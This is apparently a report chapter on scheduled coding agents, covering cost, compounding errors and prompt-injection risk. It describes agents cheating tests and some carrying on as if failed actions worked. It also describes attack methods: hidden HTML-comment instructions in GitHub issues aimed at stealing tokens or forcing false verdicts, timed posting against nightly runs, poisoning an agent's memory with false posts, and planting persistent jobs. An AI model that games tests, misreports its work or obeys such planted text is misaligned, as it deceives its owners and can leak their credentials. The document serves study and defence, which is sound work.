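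The most effective remedy in Ozer and Nti's study was to tell agents that if a test contradicted the specification, they should follow the specification, leave the test failing and explain the conflict, and that this was an acceptable outcome. With this instruction, none of the seven models cheated in any of 280 attempts. Gloaguen and colleagues similarly found that agents given bugs that were already fixed did better when the prompt allowed them to change nothing. In both cases, the agents needed an acceptable way to finish without completing the task as stated, and Macedo's "no-op" and "blocked" serve this purpose. Real projects are harder because the agent may not know whether the test or the code is wrong.

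### When two agents keep each other busy

A series of runs can also continue indefinitely even if every run succeeds. Suppose a developer's agent checks a pull request every five minutes and addresses new comments, while a colleague's agent reviews each new version. The colleague's agent asks for a clearer variable name, the developer's agent changes it, and the new version triggers another review. Wynter's agents edited most of the correct pull requests they reviewed, so the reviewing agent may well request another change every time. Limiting the attempts within each run wouldn't stop this, because each run needs only one attempt.

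The best-documented case comes from *Agents of Chaos*, a 2026 study of OpenClaw agents. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) recounts that a person who didn't own the agents could trap two of them in a circular exchange that lasted at least nine days. An attacker could also get an agent to set up a background job that kept checking for something, with no clear condition for stopping. Somebody caused both problems deliberately, so these cases don't show how often such problems happen by accident. But they show that agents may not notice on their own that an exchange isn't making progress.

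The nine-day exchange used only about 60,000 tokens, or fewer than 7,000 a day, so a spending limit would probably not have stopped it. Software that looks for identical commands might also miss such an exchange if the wording changes each time. A more direct safeguard is to limit how many times agents may reply to one another before a person joins in. For the pull request, the developer could allow three rounds of changes in response to automated reviews and leave the remaining comments for the morning.

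### What the idle checks cost

A no-op produces very little text, so most of its cost comes from what the model reads before it decides to do nothing. A rough estimate is therefore:

cost per day = runs per day × tokens read per run × price per token

In February 2026, Notebookcheck's *Free to use AI tool can burn through hundreds of Dollars* described an OpenClaw user whose agent checked every 30 minutes for pending tasks, such as a reminder to buy milk. Each check sent about 120,000 tokens to a Claude Opus model and cost about $0.75, so around 25 checks in one night cost $18.75. At that rate, a day of 48 checks would cost $36 and a week would cost $252, even if no task was ever pending.

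Prompt caching doesn't help when checks run every 30 minutes, because a five-minute cache expires 25 minutes before the next check. Checking more often could cost less. Running a check about every five minutes, just before the cache expires, would mean about 288 checks a day instead of 48, but the total would be lower if reading cached text costs less than a sixth of the full price. It would be better still to avoid sending 120,000 tokens for a trivial question.

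A growing shared session adds to the cost. Suppose the agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and history, each check adds 1,000 tokens, and there is no caching. At $6.25 per million tokens, checks every 30 minutes would cost:

| Period | Runs | Tokens read, shared session | Cost | Tokens read, fresh start | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 48 | 2.1 million | $13 | 0.96 million | $6 |
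| One week | 336 | 63 million | $394 | 6.7 million | $42 |

In a week, the shared session has seven times as many runs as in a day but costs 30 times as much. By the end of the week it has grown to about 356,000 tokens. That fits easily into a one-million-token window, so the harness may never compact it. Larger context windows reduce the risk that an agent loses an instruction, but they allow an idle conversation to become expensive.

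In Wynter's experiment, an agent working alone on a small pull request with a planted defect cost an average of $0.06 per run with Sonnet 5.5, $0.18 with Haiku 4.5 and $0.91 with Fable 5.1, at list prices in November 2026. Starting such a run every 30 minutes would cost $2.88, $8.64 or $43.68 a day. A simple check should cost less than a review, unless it carries a long history. The smallest model wasn't the cheapest, so it makes sense to measure the cost of a schedule before choosing a model for it.

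Total spending doesn't show whether the work was worth the money. Macedo proposes measuring cost per accepted change, which is the money or tokens spent divided by the number of changes that passed verification. We can calculate this from Wynter's results by counting a repair as accepted if it removed the defects, compiled and kept the new feature.

| Setup | Cost per run | Accepted repairs | Cost per accepted repair |
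|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 alone | $0.06 | 46% | $0.13 |
| Sonnet 5.5 with the checker | $0.17 | 90% | $0.19 |
| Haiku 4.5 alone | $0.18 | 26% | $0.70 |
| Haiku 4.5 with the checker | $0.42 | 69% | $0.61 |
| Fable 5.1 alone | $0.91 | 45% | $2.03 |
| Fable 5.1 with the checker | $1.73 | 93% | $1.86 |

On these figures, Sonnet 5.5 alone looks best, but they leave out licence fees and the time people spend on review. If a careful review takes 20 minutes, a developer would spend about 44 minutes reviewing for each good repair from Sonnet 5.5 alone and about 22 with the checker, a saving worth far more than the six-cent difference in cost.

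Cost per accepted change can also reward unnecessary work. On a quiet project, every correct no-op raises the figure, because it costs money and produces no change. An agent that makes small, unnecessary improvements will appear more efficient if a busy reviewer accepts them. Counting correct no-ops separately, as useful results, helps avoid this.

The cheapest way to handle a run with nothing to do is not to start the model. Anthropic recommends using scripts for work that follows fixed rules, and matching the interval between runs to how often things change. For the dependency check, a short script can compare the project's library versions with the latest ones and start the agent only if there is a new version it hasn't already handled. If that happens on three nights out of 30, the agent runs three times instead of 30 and has 27 fewer chances to do unnecessary work.

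## How do errors add up over many unattended runs?

The nightly dependency check may work correctly for weeks before it does something harmful, such as deleting a branch that a colleague still needs. Even if that is unlikely on any one night, it becomes more likely as the nights go by. If each run has probability p of a harmful action, and the runs are independent of each other, the chance of at least one harmful action in n runs is:

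1 − (1 − p)^n

Here 1 − p is the chance that one run is harmless, and (1 − p)^n is the chance that all n runs are harmless.

Suppose each run has a 0.5% chance of taking a harmful action. This value is an illustration, since nobody appears to have measured the rate for scheduled coding agents. An hourly schedule starts 168 runs a week, so the chance of at least one harmful action in a week is 1 − 0.995^168, or about 57%.

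| Schedule | Runs | p = 0.5% | p = 0.05% | p = 0.005% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly for 30 days | 30 | 14% | 1.5% | 0.15% |
| Hourly for a week | 168 | 57% | 8% | 0.8% |
| Every 30 minutes for 30 days | 1,440 | 99.9% | 51% | 7% |
| Every five minutes for a week | 2,016 | Over 99.9% | 64% | 10% |

A developer can't establish from a few trial runs that the chance of a run causing harm is low enough. If that chance were 0.5%, five runs in a row would all be harmless 97.5% of the time. To be 95% confident that it is below 0.5%, a developer would need about 600 harmless runs in a row.

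The table probably exaggerates the danger of frequent schedules, because a run that finds nothing to do is usually safer than one that edits code. A better estimate counts only the runs in which the agent has work to do. If a script starts the dependency check on only three nights out of 30, the 14% in the first row falls to 1.5%.

### Why runs are not independent

Scheduled runs share a prompt, a model and a repository, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose 200 developers each schedule one prompt to run hourly for a week. If every prompt has a 0.5% risk of harm in each run, we should expect 168 harmful runs, spread across about 114 developers. If instead 199 of the prompts are safe and one is ambiguous enough that the agent misreads it every time, the average risk and the expected total are the same, but all 168 harmful runs happen to one developer.

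A supervised first run would expose a consistent fault, such as the ambiguous prompt, but would probably miss one that appears once in 200 runs.

One run can also leave behind a mistake that makes the next run more likely to fail. The risk then rises as the schedule continues, so a successful trial is weak evidence that the fortieth run will succeed.

### Succeeding every time

Benchmarks usually report how often an agent succeeds on a single attempt. For a scheduled task, it is more useful to know how often the agent succeeds k times in a row, which researchers write as pass^k. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, give the usual way to estimate it. If an agent succeeded in c of m attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is

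C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The estimate is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes. With eight successes in ten attempts and k = 2, it is 28/45, or 62%. Averaging over all the tasks gives the agent's score.

Bjarnason and colleagues gave three older open models ten attempts at each of 500 bug fixes. The results varied between attempts, even at the setting that should make a model's output repeatable. Attempts often diverged within the first few percent of the text, and these small differences grew into different solutions.

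Two other studies tested newer models on other kinds of work. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 284 tasks that involved answering questions about code, writing tests and reorganising programs, with three attempts at each. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) used 507 simulated office tasks, such as refunds and insurance claims, with 20 attempts at each. The last column of the table shows what would happen if a model's chance of success were the same on every task and its attempts were independent.

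| Model | Work | Success on one attempt | Success on every attempt | Expected if all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2 | Bug fixes | 63.5% | 49.1% (five attempts) | 10% |
| GPT 5.4 in Codex | Questions, tests and reorganising code | 43.5% | 29.2% (three attempts) | 8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Office tasks | 66.5% | 47.5% (20 attempts) | 0.03% |
| Kimi K3 | Office tasks | 57.4% | 17.6% (20 attempts) | Under 0.01% |

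All four models succeeded on every attempt at far more tasks than the last column predicts, because some tasks are reliably easy for a model and others are reliably hard. Opus 5 never failed on 47.5% of the office tasks, but succeeded in only about 36% of its attempts at the rest. Someone scheduling a task therefore needs to know which group it belongs to, and an average score doesn't show that.

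Many of the failed office attempts also ended cleanly, after the agent had made valid changes to the records. In about 80% of failures, the main problem was that the agent didn't recover from a tool error or a failed lookup. It sometimes carried on as if the action had worked. The "Succeeded" label on a Claude Code cloud task wouldn't reveal such failures.

Greater accuracy doesn't necessarily make an agent much more consistent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from the previous two years on general assistant and customer service tasks, running each task five times. Accuracy improved considerably over that period, but the paper's overall measure of reliability improved only slightly. Many models also gave different results when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. A stored prompt avoids this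 variation because its wording stays the same, but wording that confuses the model may do so in every run.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent needs to be more reliable when it works with less supervision. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be a useful assistant if a person reviews its work, but unacceptable if nobody does and its failures are unpredictable.

### Building on a broken repository

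In all of these experiments, every attempt at a task started from the same point, whereas each run of a scheduled coding agent can change the code that the next run starts from. If Wednesday's run introduces a bug and someone merges the change, Thursday's run has to work with that bug.

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested this situation with ten models, including some of the newest. They built 280 chains of 20 requests each from the histories of 140 Python projects. The agent received each request in a fresh conversation and worked on the code it had left after the previous request. Hidden tests checked the code after every request, but the agent never learned the results. The setup closely resembles a series of fresh-start runs, although there was no timer and every request needed new work.

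On average, the agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time. If failures were independent, 0.95^20, or 36%, of the 20-request chains would have no failures. The actual share with neither a failed request nor a newly broken test was 39%. In total, 51% of chains ended with all the tests passing, because some agents repaired earlier damage. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 67% of its chains, compared with 39% for the older Opus 4.8, so newer models may handle long chains considerably better.

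Here the simple formula predicts well whether anything goes wrong, but it can't describe what happens afterwards. The table shows how often three of the models completed a request, by the number of earlier requests in the chain that had failed.

| Model | No earlier failures | One | Two | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.5% | 93.6% | 91.9% | 78.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.8% | 92.2% | 86.0% | 61.1% |
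| Claude Fable 5 | 93.3% | 88.2% | 84.4% | 81.0% |

Part of this decline could reflect difficult projects, where agents fail both early and late. To check this, Cuadron and Gupta also gave agents the same requests on the original developers' code. Depending on the model, agents failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often on a broken repository than on the developers' version, so earlier mistakes do seem to cause later ones.

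The agents rarely noticed that they had inherited a problem. They submitted work once their own tests passed, even if those tests missed the mistake, and in later requests they fixed only 14% to 33% of the test failures. Models asked to judge whether finished code was correct were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing, so a second agent that only reads the code may be a weak check.

In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents struggle because their own code is harder to work with than code written by people. They used 100 series of three small maintenance tasks, for which the original developers had typically changed about 17 lines. Agents attempted each later task twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from their own.

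Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they started from their own changes. But two-thirds of those starting points already failed tests from earlier tasks. When the inherited code passed all the earlier tests and the next task wasn't already solved, the disadvantage disappeared. Cuadron and Gupta similarly found that when agents' code had passed the hidden tests, agents did almost as well on it as on the developers' code, within four points for every model compared. The main danger in a schedule is therefore that a mistake goes unnoticed, and it matters much less that an agent wrote the code.

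Older models had the same problem over longer periods. In *SWE-CI* (2026), a test of repeated maintenance, most models got through fewer than a quarter of the projects without breaking something that had worked. Most also broke things more often as the work continued. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) describes a "snowball effect" in one large project. Gemini 3 Flash, an inexpensive model, did better on separate tasks than GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did when they were building on their own earlier work.

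Starting each run with an empty conversation doesn't remove bugs left by earlier runs, because they are in the files. A false note from an earlier run can persist in the same way. In their LOOPSBENCH experiments, Li and colleagues counted an average of 0.17 breakages per run with the fresh-start Ralph loop, compared with 0.34 for Codex's persistent-goal mode and 0.13 for Claude Code's version.

An outside check helps, but the agent also has to act on it correctly. After each failed request, Cuadron and Gupta told agents only that verification had failed and gave them one chance to repair the work. The share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%, but the repairs sometimes caused new damage, and the share of chains in which a working test broke rose by three to nine percentage points. Agents fixed more of their mistakes when the message named the failing test, which suggests that a scheduled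 agent should receive the test output.

### Code that gets harder to change

Code can also deteriorate while its tests still pass. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 36 programming problems divided into 196 stages, or checkpoints. One problem begins with a tool that searches Python files for words and text patterns. Later checkpoints add other programming languages, searches by code structure, and automatic corrections. An agent that wrote the first version only for Python might have to rewrite much of it at the second checkpoint.

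The agent starts with an empty folder and extends its own code at each checkpoint. Every checkpoint runs in a fresh container (an isolated environment), and only the project folder carries over. The agent sees the new specification and its previous code, but not the earlier conversation or the tests. To pass a checkpoint, the code must pass the new tests and those for all earlier checkpoints.

The first of two quality measures, structural erosion, shows how much of a program's complexity is concentrated in complicated functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity (CC), which counts the independent paths through a function and rises with each decision point, such as an "if". For each function f, Orlanski and colleagues calculate a "mass" from its complexity and its number of lines:

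mass(f) = CC(f) × √lines(f)

erosion = total mass of functions with CC above 10 / total mass of all functions

Suppose a program has one function with 100 lines and a complexity of 20, and two functions with 25 lines and a complexity of 5 each. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have 25 each, so erosion is 200/250, or 0.8. If the agent adds branches to the large function instead of writing new functions, erosion rises.

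The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicated or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code:

verbosity = lines that are duplicated or match a wasteful pattern / all lines

A line that meets both conditions counts only once.

In the May 2026 version of the study, the best of 15 models, GPT 5.5, passed 14.8% of checkpoints, and no model completed a whole problem. This score is low partly because one early mistake can make every later checkpoint fail. If we ignore the tests from earlier checkpoints, GPT 5.5 passed 28.1%. Erosion rose during 77% of the attempts, and verbosity rose during 75.5%. The average checkpoint cost 2.2 times as much at the end of a problem as at the start.

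In one problem, Opus 4.7 kept adding to the program's main function, which grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight checkpoints. The model handled seven settings with nearly identical pairs of branches instead of writing one shared function. Programs written by people also deteriorate, but more slowly. The agents' code was on average 2.0 times as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as the code in 473 open-source Python projects. Erosion increased in only 53% of the human projects whose history the researchers could compare.

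Asking for better code improved the first version more than it slowed the later decline. With a prompt that listed bad habits to avoid, GPT 5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of checkpoints it passed also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Its code still got worse as the problem progressed. GPT 5.4 was an exception, because its code improved over time with the same prompt. A scheduled agent usually inherits an existing project, so a prompt that mainly improves the first version may help it less.

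It isn't clear how much this deterioration affects later work. Orlanski and colleagues found almost no correlation between erosion and whether the next checkpoint passed (−0.02), and only a weak one with its cost (0.17). The number of lines predicted cost better (0.50). This fits the finding that undetected mistakes harm later runs more than untidy code does. But eight checkpoints may be too few for untidiness to have much effect, and the study didn't measure how hard the code was for people to review.

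SlopCodeBench also differs from scheduled maintenance because its specification changes at every checkpoint, and the agent may have to redesign the program. The dependency check usually makes a small change, or none, to a program that people designed, so each run should do much less damage. But it may run hundreds of times without anyone looking at the program's overall structure. The small tasks in the study by Pan and colleagues are probably a better guide to scheduled maintenance, although each series contained only three of them.

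There appear to be no SlopCodeBench results for models newer than GPT 5.5. The chains of 20 requests cover newer models, but they measure whether the code works rather than its erosion or verbosity. Newer models therefore seem to make fewer mistakes over a long series of requests, but we don't know whether their code also deteriorates more slowly.

### A compiler from nearly 2,000 sessions

Long series of runs can also produce software that works. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, describes an experiment in which sixteen agents using Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can execute. Each agent ran in a Ralph-style loop, with a fresh container for every session. The agents shared only files, including progress notes and small text files marking which tasks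 were taken, so that two agents wouldn't do the same work.

The project took two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000. It produced a 100,000-line compiler that can build a working version of Linux for three processor families and passes 99% of the tests in most standard test suites. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, reports that Chris Lattner, who created LLVM and Swift, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

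The experiment's loop ran continuously rather than on a timer, and the agents always had work to do. Even so, it shows that mistakes don't have to accumulate until a project collapses. If each run has a chance p of introducing a serious mistake, and a check catches a share c of such mistakes, the chance that one gets through in a run is p × (1 − c). With p = 0.5% and a check that catches 90%, that chance falls to 0.05%, and the risk of at least one getting through over 168 runs falls from 57% to 8%.

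Carlini put most of the effort into this kind of checking. Near the end of the project, the agents often broke existing features when they added new ones, so Carlini set up continuous integration with stricter rules to prevent this. When the agents tried to compile Linux, all 16 kept finding the same bug and overwriting each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the files with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the new one. If the result failed, the fault lay in the files compiled with the new compiler, so different agents could work on different bugs.

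The model mattered as well as the strict tests. When Carlini tried the same project with earlier models, the first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test collections but couldn't compile any large real project. Even with Opus 4.6 and strict tests, new features and fixes frequently broke existing functions when Carlini tried to remove the compiler's remaining limitations. The programs the compiler produces run more slowly than those GCC produces with all its optimisations turned off, and the compiler relies on GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs.

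The agents also had human help. Nobody approved each change, but Carlini watched for recurring mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. Mistakes also had small consequences because the agents worked in containers without internet access, on a program that nobody depended on. One agent accidentally ran a command that shut down its own loop. This was harmless there, but the same command could have stopped other people's work on a company server.

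Few projects have a reference like GCC to check their results against. The dependency check relies on the project's own tests, which may be incomplete and which an agent may be able to edit. If version 5 of a library rounds prices differently and no test covers rounding, the agent will open a pull request in which every test passes. Once someone merges it, the next night's run will start from code that produces wrong prices, and the tests still won't detect the error.

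## How can outsiders influence an agent that reads their text on a timer?

The nightly dependency check has to read comments on GitHub, because that is where the maintainer explained why version 5 of the database library doesn't work. But on a public project, anyone with a GitHub account can comment. A stranger could tell the agent to send them the project's passwords, or falsely claim that the problem with version 5 has been solved, and the agent may act on either comment.

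The first comment is a prompt injection, which is text placed in material the agent reads that the agent follows as if it were an instruction. This can work because a model receives its instructions and the material it works on as a single stream of text. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) explains that the model has no reliable way to tell the two apart.

The second comment contains no instructions. If the agent believes it, it will propose the wrong upgrade while correctly following its owner's instructions. This is harder to prevent, because a developer can tell the agent never to obey comments, but the agent has to believe some of them to do the dependency check. Otherwise it would ignore the maintainer's refusal too. It therefore has to judge who is writing and whether they are right.

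Some attacks combine the two. In one case, Nakibly and Babo found a hidden note containing a claim that an issue had already passed review and an instruction for the project's agent to record a pass.

### What a schedule adds

To influence a scheduled agent, an outsider only has to leave text where the agent will look. The agent opens whatever issues, comments, emails or web pages its prompt covers, including ones its owner has never seen. When a developer asks an agent to look into an issue, the developer has usually read at least the issue's title.

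Event-driven agents are exposed in much the same way, and an outsider can often start them just by opening an issue. But an agent that sorts each new issue as it arrives may read an attack only once, while one that goes through all the open issues every night may read it every night. Closing an issue doesn't remove its text, and 34 of the 43 attacks on GitHub that Nakibly and Babo identified were still readable on 10 November 2026, including one from December 2025.

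If the agent reads the attack once a night and has an independent 2% chance of following it each time, it has a 45% chance of following it at least once in 30 nights. Repeated readings by one model aren't fully independent, so the real figure may be lower, but each switch to a different model gives the attack another chance to work.

A timer also makes the agent predictable. If its comments appear at 2:07 every night, an outsider can post text shortly before then and edit it before the maintainers wake up. Because the agent may read dozens of issues in one run, text in one issue can affect what it does with the others. In a Microsoft Azure project, somebody posted three issues to try to make the project's agent change the labels on an unrelated pull request.

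The agent reads outsiders' text while holding its owner's credentials, and nobody is there for it to ask about a suspicious message. A stranger who can only comment may therefore get it to do things that only the owner is allowed to do.

The owner may not see the text even if they look for it. Most of the attacks Nakibly and Babo studied used HTML comments, which are part of an issue's raw text but don't appear on the GitHub page. The maintainer sees an ordinary bug report, but the agent also receives the hidden comment. If the run ends without reporting anything, the owner has little reason to investigate.

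### Attacks in real repositories

Nakibly and Babo searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments from August 2025 to September 2026 for hidden text, although coverage before June 2026 was incomplete. Two models screened the text, software removed text from projects' own templates, and people reviewed the remaining 5,251 items. The reviewers found 2,281 hidden texts aimed at AI agents. Only 43 were attacks, or about one in every 3.3 million items searched.

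The attackers seem to have chosen their targets carefully. In 24 cases, they addressed a specific agent that the project ran, usually one that sorts and labels new issues. In 19 cases, they attacked projects belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. In nine cases, they named the agent's own tools or output fields, which they must have looked up in the project's configuration.

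| What the attacker wanted | Attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets, such as passwords and access tokens | 19 | Get a triage agent to reveal the token it uses on GitHub |
| A side job done with the agent's access | 16 | Get agents to star and follow the attacker's projects |
| A false verdict | 8 | Get a triage agent to pass an issue without checking it |

One of the side jobs needed no technical skill. The owner of a small Discord game had a coding agent implement players' requests, and one player asked for a new command that would also secretly give them a million points. The agent was supposed to do what players asked, so it had to recognise that this part of the request was illegitimate.

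To estimate whether the attacks could work, Nakibly and Babo replayed all 43 against five models with simulated tools. Three Claude models (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5) and GPT-5.6 Terra never carried out the hidden instructions. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, carried them out in eight attacks (19%), seven of which targeted triage agents. When the researchers removed the HTML comments, it followed none.

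The choice of model for scheduled work can put cost and security in conflict. OpenClaw's *Automation payloads*, documentation from September 2026, recommends lighter models for routine scheduled work such as triage because they are cheaper and faster. That makes sense for a task that runs 48 times a day, but the cheaper model may also be the most likely to follow instructions in an outsider's text.

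A refusal protects the project's secrets but leaves the work undone. Opus 5.5 returned no answer to 22 of the 43 items when the hidden text was present, compared with six when it was removed. An outsider may therefore be able to stop a nightly check for weeks by leaving text that the model refuses to process.

The replay allowed each model only one response per attack, so it couldn't show how longer attacks would end. It also didn't reproduce the projects' own prompts and protections. The search covered only hidden text, so the true number of attempts is higher. Nakibly and Babo didn't establish how many of the attacks succeeded against the intended agents.

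### Timers and events in the documented cases

The case with the clearest consequences involved Cline, a company that makes a coding agent. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the company set up Claude in December 2025 to triage new GitHub issues. Any GitHub user could start this agent by opening an issue, and it could run shell commands. On 1 January 2026, the security researcher Adnan Khan reported that an attacker could take control of the agent through a malicious issue title.

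The triage agent couldn't change Cline's code or publish software. But it shared stored files with the nightly release job, which had the publishing credentials. An attacker who controlled the agent could leave altered files and wait for the release job to use them.

Cline didn't act on the report until Khan made the flaw public on 9 February, and then it deleted the wrong credential. On 17 February, someone used the credential that still worked to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw on users' computers. That version was available for about eight hours. Cline considers the addition harmless, but the attacker could have added something worse.

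SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the attacker obtained the credential, so we can't be sure that prompt injection played a part. In the route Khan described, an event starts the agent, but a timer starts the release job, so the attacker doesn't need a way to start a release.

Other cases are demonstrations by researchers. In *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*, Underhill (2026) reports that the security company Novee could compromise automated workflows in the three companies' own repositories with a single GitHub issue. Security Arsenal's *Claude Code & Gemini CLI Prompt-Injection Attack* (2026) says that on OpenAI's repository, the technique could take over "the next scheduled agent run". This is the closest thing to a documented attack on an agent that runs on a timer, but "scheduled" may only mean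 that the run was next in line.

In *GitLost*, Levi describes a similar attack on GitHub's Agentic Workflows. An outsider could obtain data from an organisation's private repositories by posting an issue in a public one. Levi doesn't specify in the summary what started the agent.

| Date | Case | Kind of evidence | What started the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | A public issue leads an agent to leak private repositories through a GitHub connection | Demonstration | Probably a person, since such agents fetch issues on demand |
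| December 2025 to February 2026 | Cline's triage agent | A confirmed flaw and a real unauthorised release, with an unconfirmed link between them | A new issue; a timer started the release job |
| October 2025 to September 2026 | 43 hidden attacks on GitHub | Real attempts, with unknown results | Usually a new issue, for the triage agents |
| July 2026 | GitLost | Demonstration | Not specified |
| August 2026 | Novee's attacks on three companies' repositories | Demonstration | Unclear; possibly a timer on OpenAI's repository |

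None of these cases clearly shows an outsider taking control of a coding agent started by a timer, so the best evidence about timers comes from a different kind of agent and a different kind of text. The lack of clear cases doesn't mean scheduled agents are safer. Event-driven agents are easier to study, because a researcher can start one and see the result within minutes.

### False posts read during a heartbeat

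In *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!*, published in March 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested whether false statements could mislead OpenClaw agents without giving them any orders. They describe the process in three steps:

1. **Exposure.** During a heartbeat, the agent reads a false post, which enters the conversation it shares with the user.
2. **Memory.** The text stays in the conversation, and the agent may also save the claim in its long-term memory files.
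3. **Behaviour.** The user later asks a related question, and the agent relies on the claim as if it were its own knowledge.

By the third step, the agent may no longer have any record of where the claim came from. If a user asks an agent to search the web, the answer will probably come with a source they can check, but after a heartbeat the same claim may appear as advice without one.

The researchers built a private copy of Moltbook, a Reddit-style website used mostly by AI agents, so they could control what their agents read without misleading agents on the real site. They set up five Claude Haiku 4.5 agents with different personalities and wrote false posts for nine scenarios. Three posts recommended versions of real software packages with known security flaws. Three promoted invented financial services with hidden weaknesses, and three discussed academic papers that didn't exist.

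In the first test, each agent read a false post during a heartbeat and then answered a related question in the same conversation. The posts were most persuasive when they came from a moderator and all the comments agreed with them. Under those conditions, they misled the agent with the "bold" personality in 61% of cases and the "skeptical" one in 17%. The average across all five agents was 47%, or 55% for the software questions alone, which closely resemble the choices involved in a dependency check.

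Agreement in the comments mattered more than the moderator's status. That helps an attacker, who can easily create several accounts but may not be able to become a moderator. Access to web search lowered the overall average only to 44%, even though public security advisories listed the software flaws. Some agents didn't search, and others searched but still trusted the post.

The second test checked whether the claims lasted. After the heartbeat, the user chatted with the agent about other things and, in most versions, asked it to save what it had learned. The researchers then started a new conversation and asked the related question. In a third test, they made conditions more realistic by mixing the false post with 19 harmless ones and adding more harmless posts over time. The table gives the results without web search.

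| What the user asked | Saved, false post alone | Misled later | Saved, one false post in 20 | Misled later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A casual hint to note anything interesting | 27% | 18% | 9% | 4% |
| A polite request to save what it had learned | 40% | 24% | 18% | 11% |
| An instruction to save everything important | 64% | 42% | 13% | 7% |
| A request to review the whole session and save useful findings | 91% | 76% | 29% | 18% |

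The 91% and 76% figures come from a test in which the heartbeat sent the agent straight to the false post and the user later asked for a thorough save. With a realistic mixture of posts, the same request led to a misleading answer in 18% of cases, or 11% when the agent could search the web. Each percentage appears to be based on 45 runs, so the smallest ones represent only two or three cases.

No agent saved a false claim unless the user asked it to save something. But depending on its settings, OpenClaw can also have a model choose what to save before compaction, so an agent in a long conversation may save a false claim without being asked. The study also didn't measure repeated exposure. An agent that reads the same site 48 times a day will encounter far more than 20 posts.

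All the agents read the posts during heartbeats, so the experiments can't show whether this is worse than reading the same posts at the user's request. The argument that it is worse rests on OpenClaw's design, which kept the reading out of the user's sight. Haiku 4.5 is also a small and now old model, and newer ones may be more sceptical. But the finding that newer models resist hidden orders doesn't show that they are, because a model can refuse all of a stranger's orders and still believe the stranger's claims.

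Zhang and colleagues chose a social network because it combines frequent exposure with posts that users rarely see. They rated GitHub issues and pull requests as less frequent sources of exposure, where people would notice false information more easily but the consequences would be more serious. They rated the possible consequences as critical only for email and workplace chat. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (July 2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues found that a single email could alter an agent's long-term memory without its visible reply revealing the change, and could affect its behaviour in later conversations.

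### What OpenClaw has changed since

The March study used the version of OpenClaw from 24 January 2026. On 16 February, a developer proposed removing heartbeats that ended in "HEARTBEAT_OK" from the conversation's history, and a later version did so. This helps when the agent reads something and finds nothing to report, but if it reports anything to the user, the heartbeat stays in the conversation along with the text the agent read.

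After the autumn redesign, the default check still runs in the shared conversation unless users choose a separate one, according to OpenClaw's November documentation. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on the redesigned version, so we don't know how much the rates have changed.

### Instructions that change after the owner approves them

An outsider has more lasting influence if the agent's own instructions come from a page the outsider controls. For example, Moltbook's setup instructions had agents add a recurring item to their heartbeat to download a page from the site and follow it.

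The owner may have read that page when they connected the agent, but the agent follows whatever the page contains at the next wake-up. Moltbook's operators, or anyone who broke into the site, could therefore give new orders to every agent that followed the setup instructions. Moltbook claimed more than 1.5 million registered agents within weeks of its launch, so one edit might have reached a very large number. The March study didn't test this route, because its attackers could only write posts and comments.

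A coding agent has the same weakness if its stored prompt tells it to follow a guide on someone else's website. The owner has approved the address, but the text there can change every night.

Notes that agents leave for one another can give outsiders a similar opening. Two-thirds of the hidden texts in Nakibly and Babo's search were messages from projects to their own agents. In one project, an agent posts a hidden claim before working on an issue, waits eight seconds and rereads the discussion. The agent with the first claim gets the issue. Anyone who can comment could post a claim in the same format, and the agents might then leave the issue alone. Other hidden messages are more sensitive, including 47 in ten projects that record an approval or a skipped check.

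Nakibly and Babo found no attack that copied a real marker, but they didn't check whether the projects verify who wrote each marker. The rate of such messages in new issues and pull requests rose fivefold between June and September 2026.

An outsider's instruction can also persist in an agent's private notes, such as the scratch of an OpenClaw job. If a malicious comment leads the agent to add a line to these notes, the line will reappear in every later run, even after a maintainer deletes the comment. OpenClaw's version numbers for the notes don't prevent this, because they only detect conflicting edits.

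Some tools let agents schedule future work, so an attacker who succeeds once could leave behind a job that keeps running without the attacker's involvement. OpenClaw limits such a job to the tools the agent had when it created the job, and the agent can't add more later. But those tools may be enough to cause harm if the agent could already read email and run commands.

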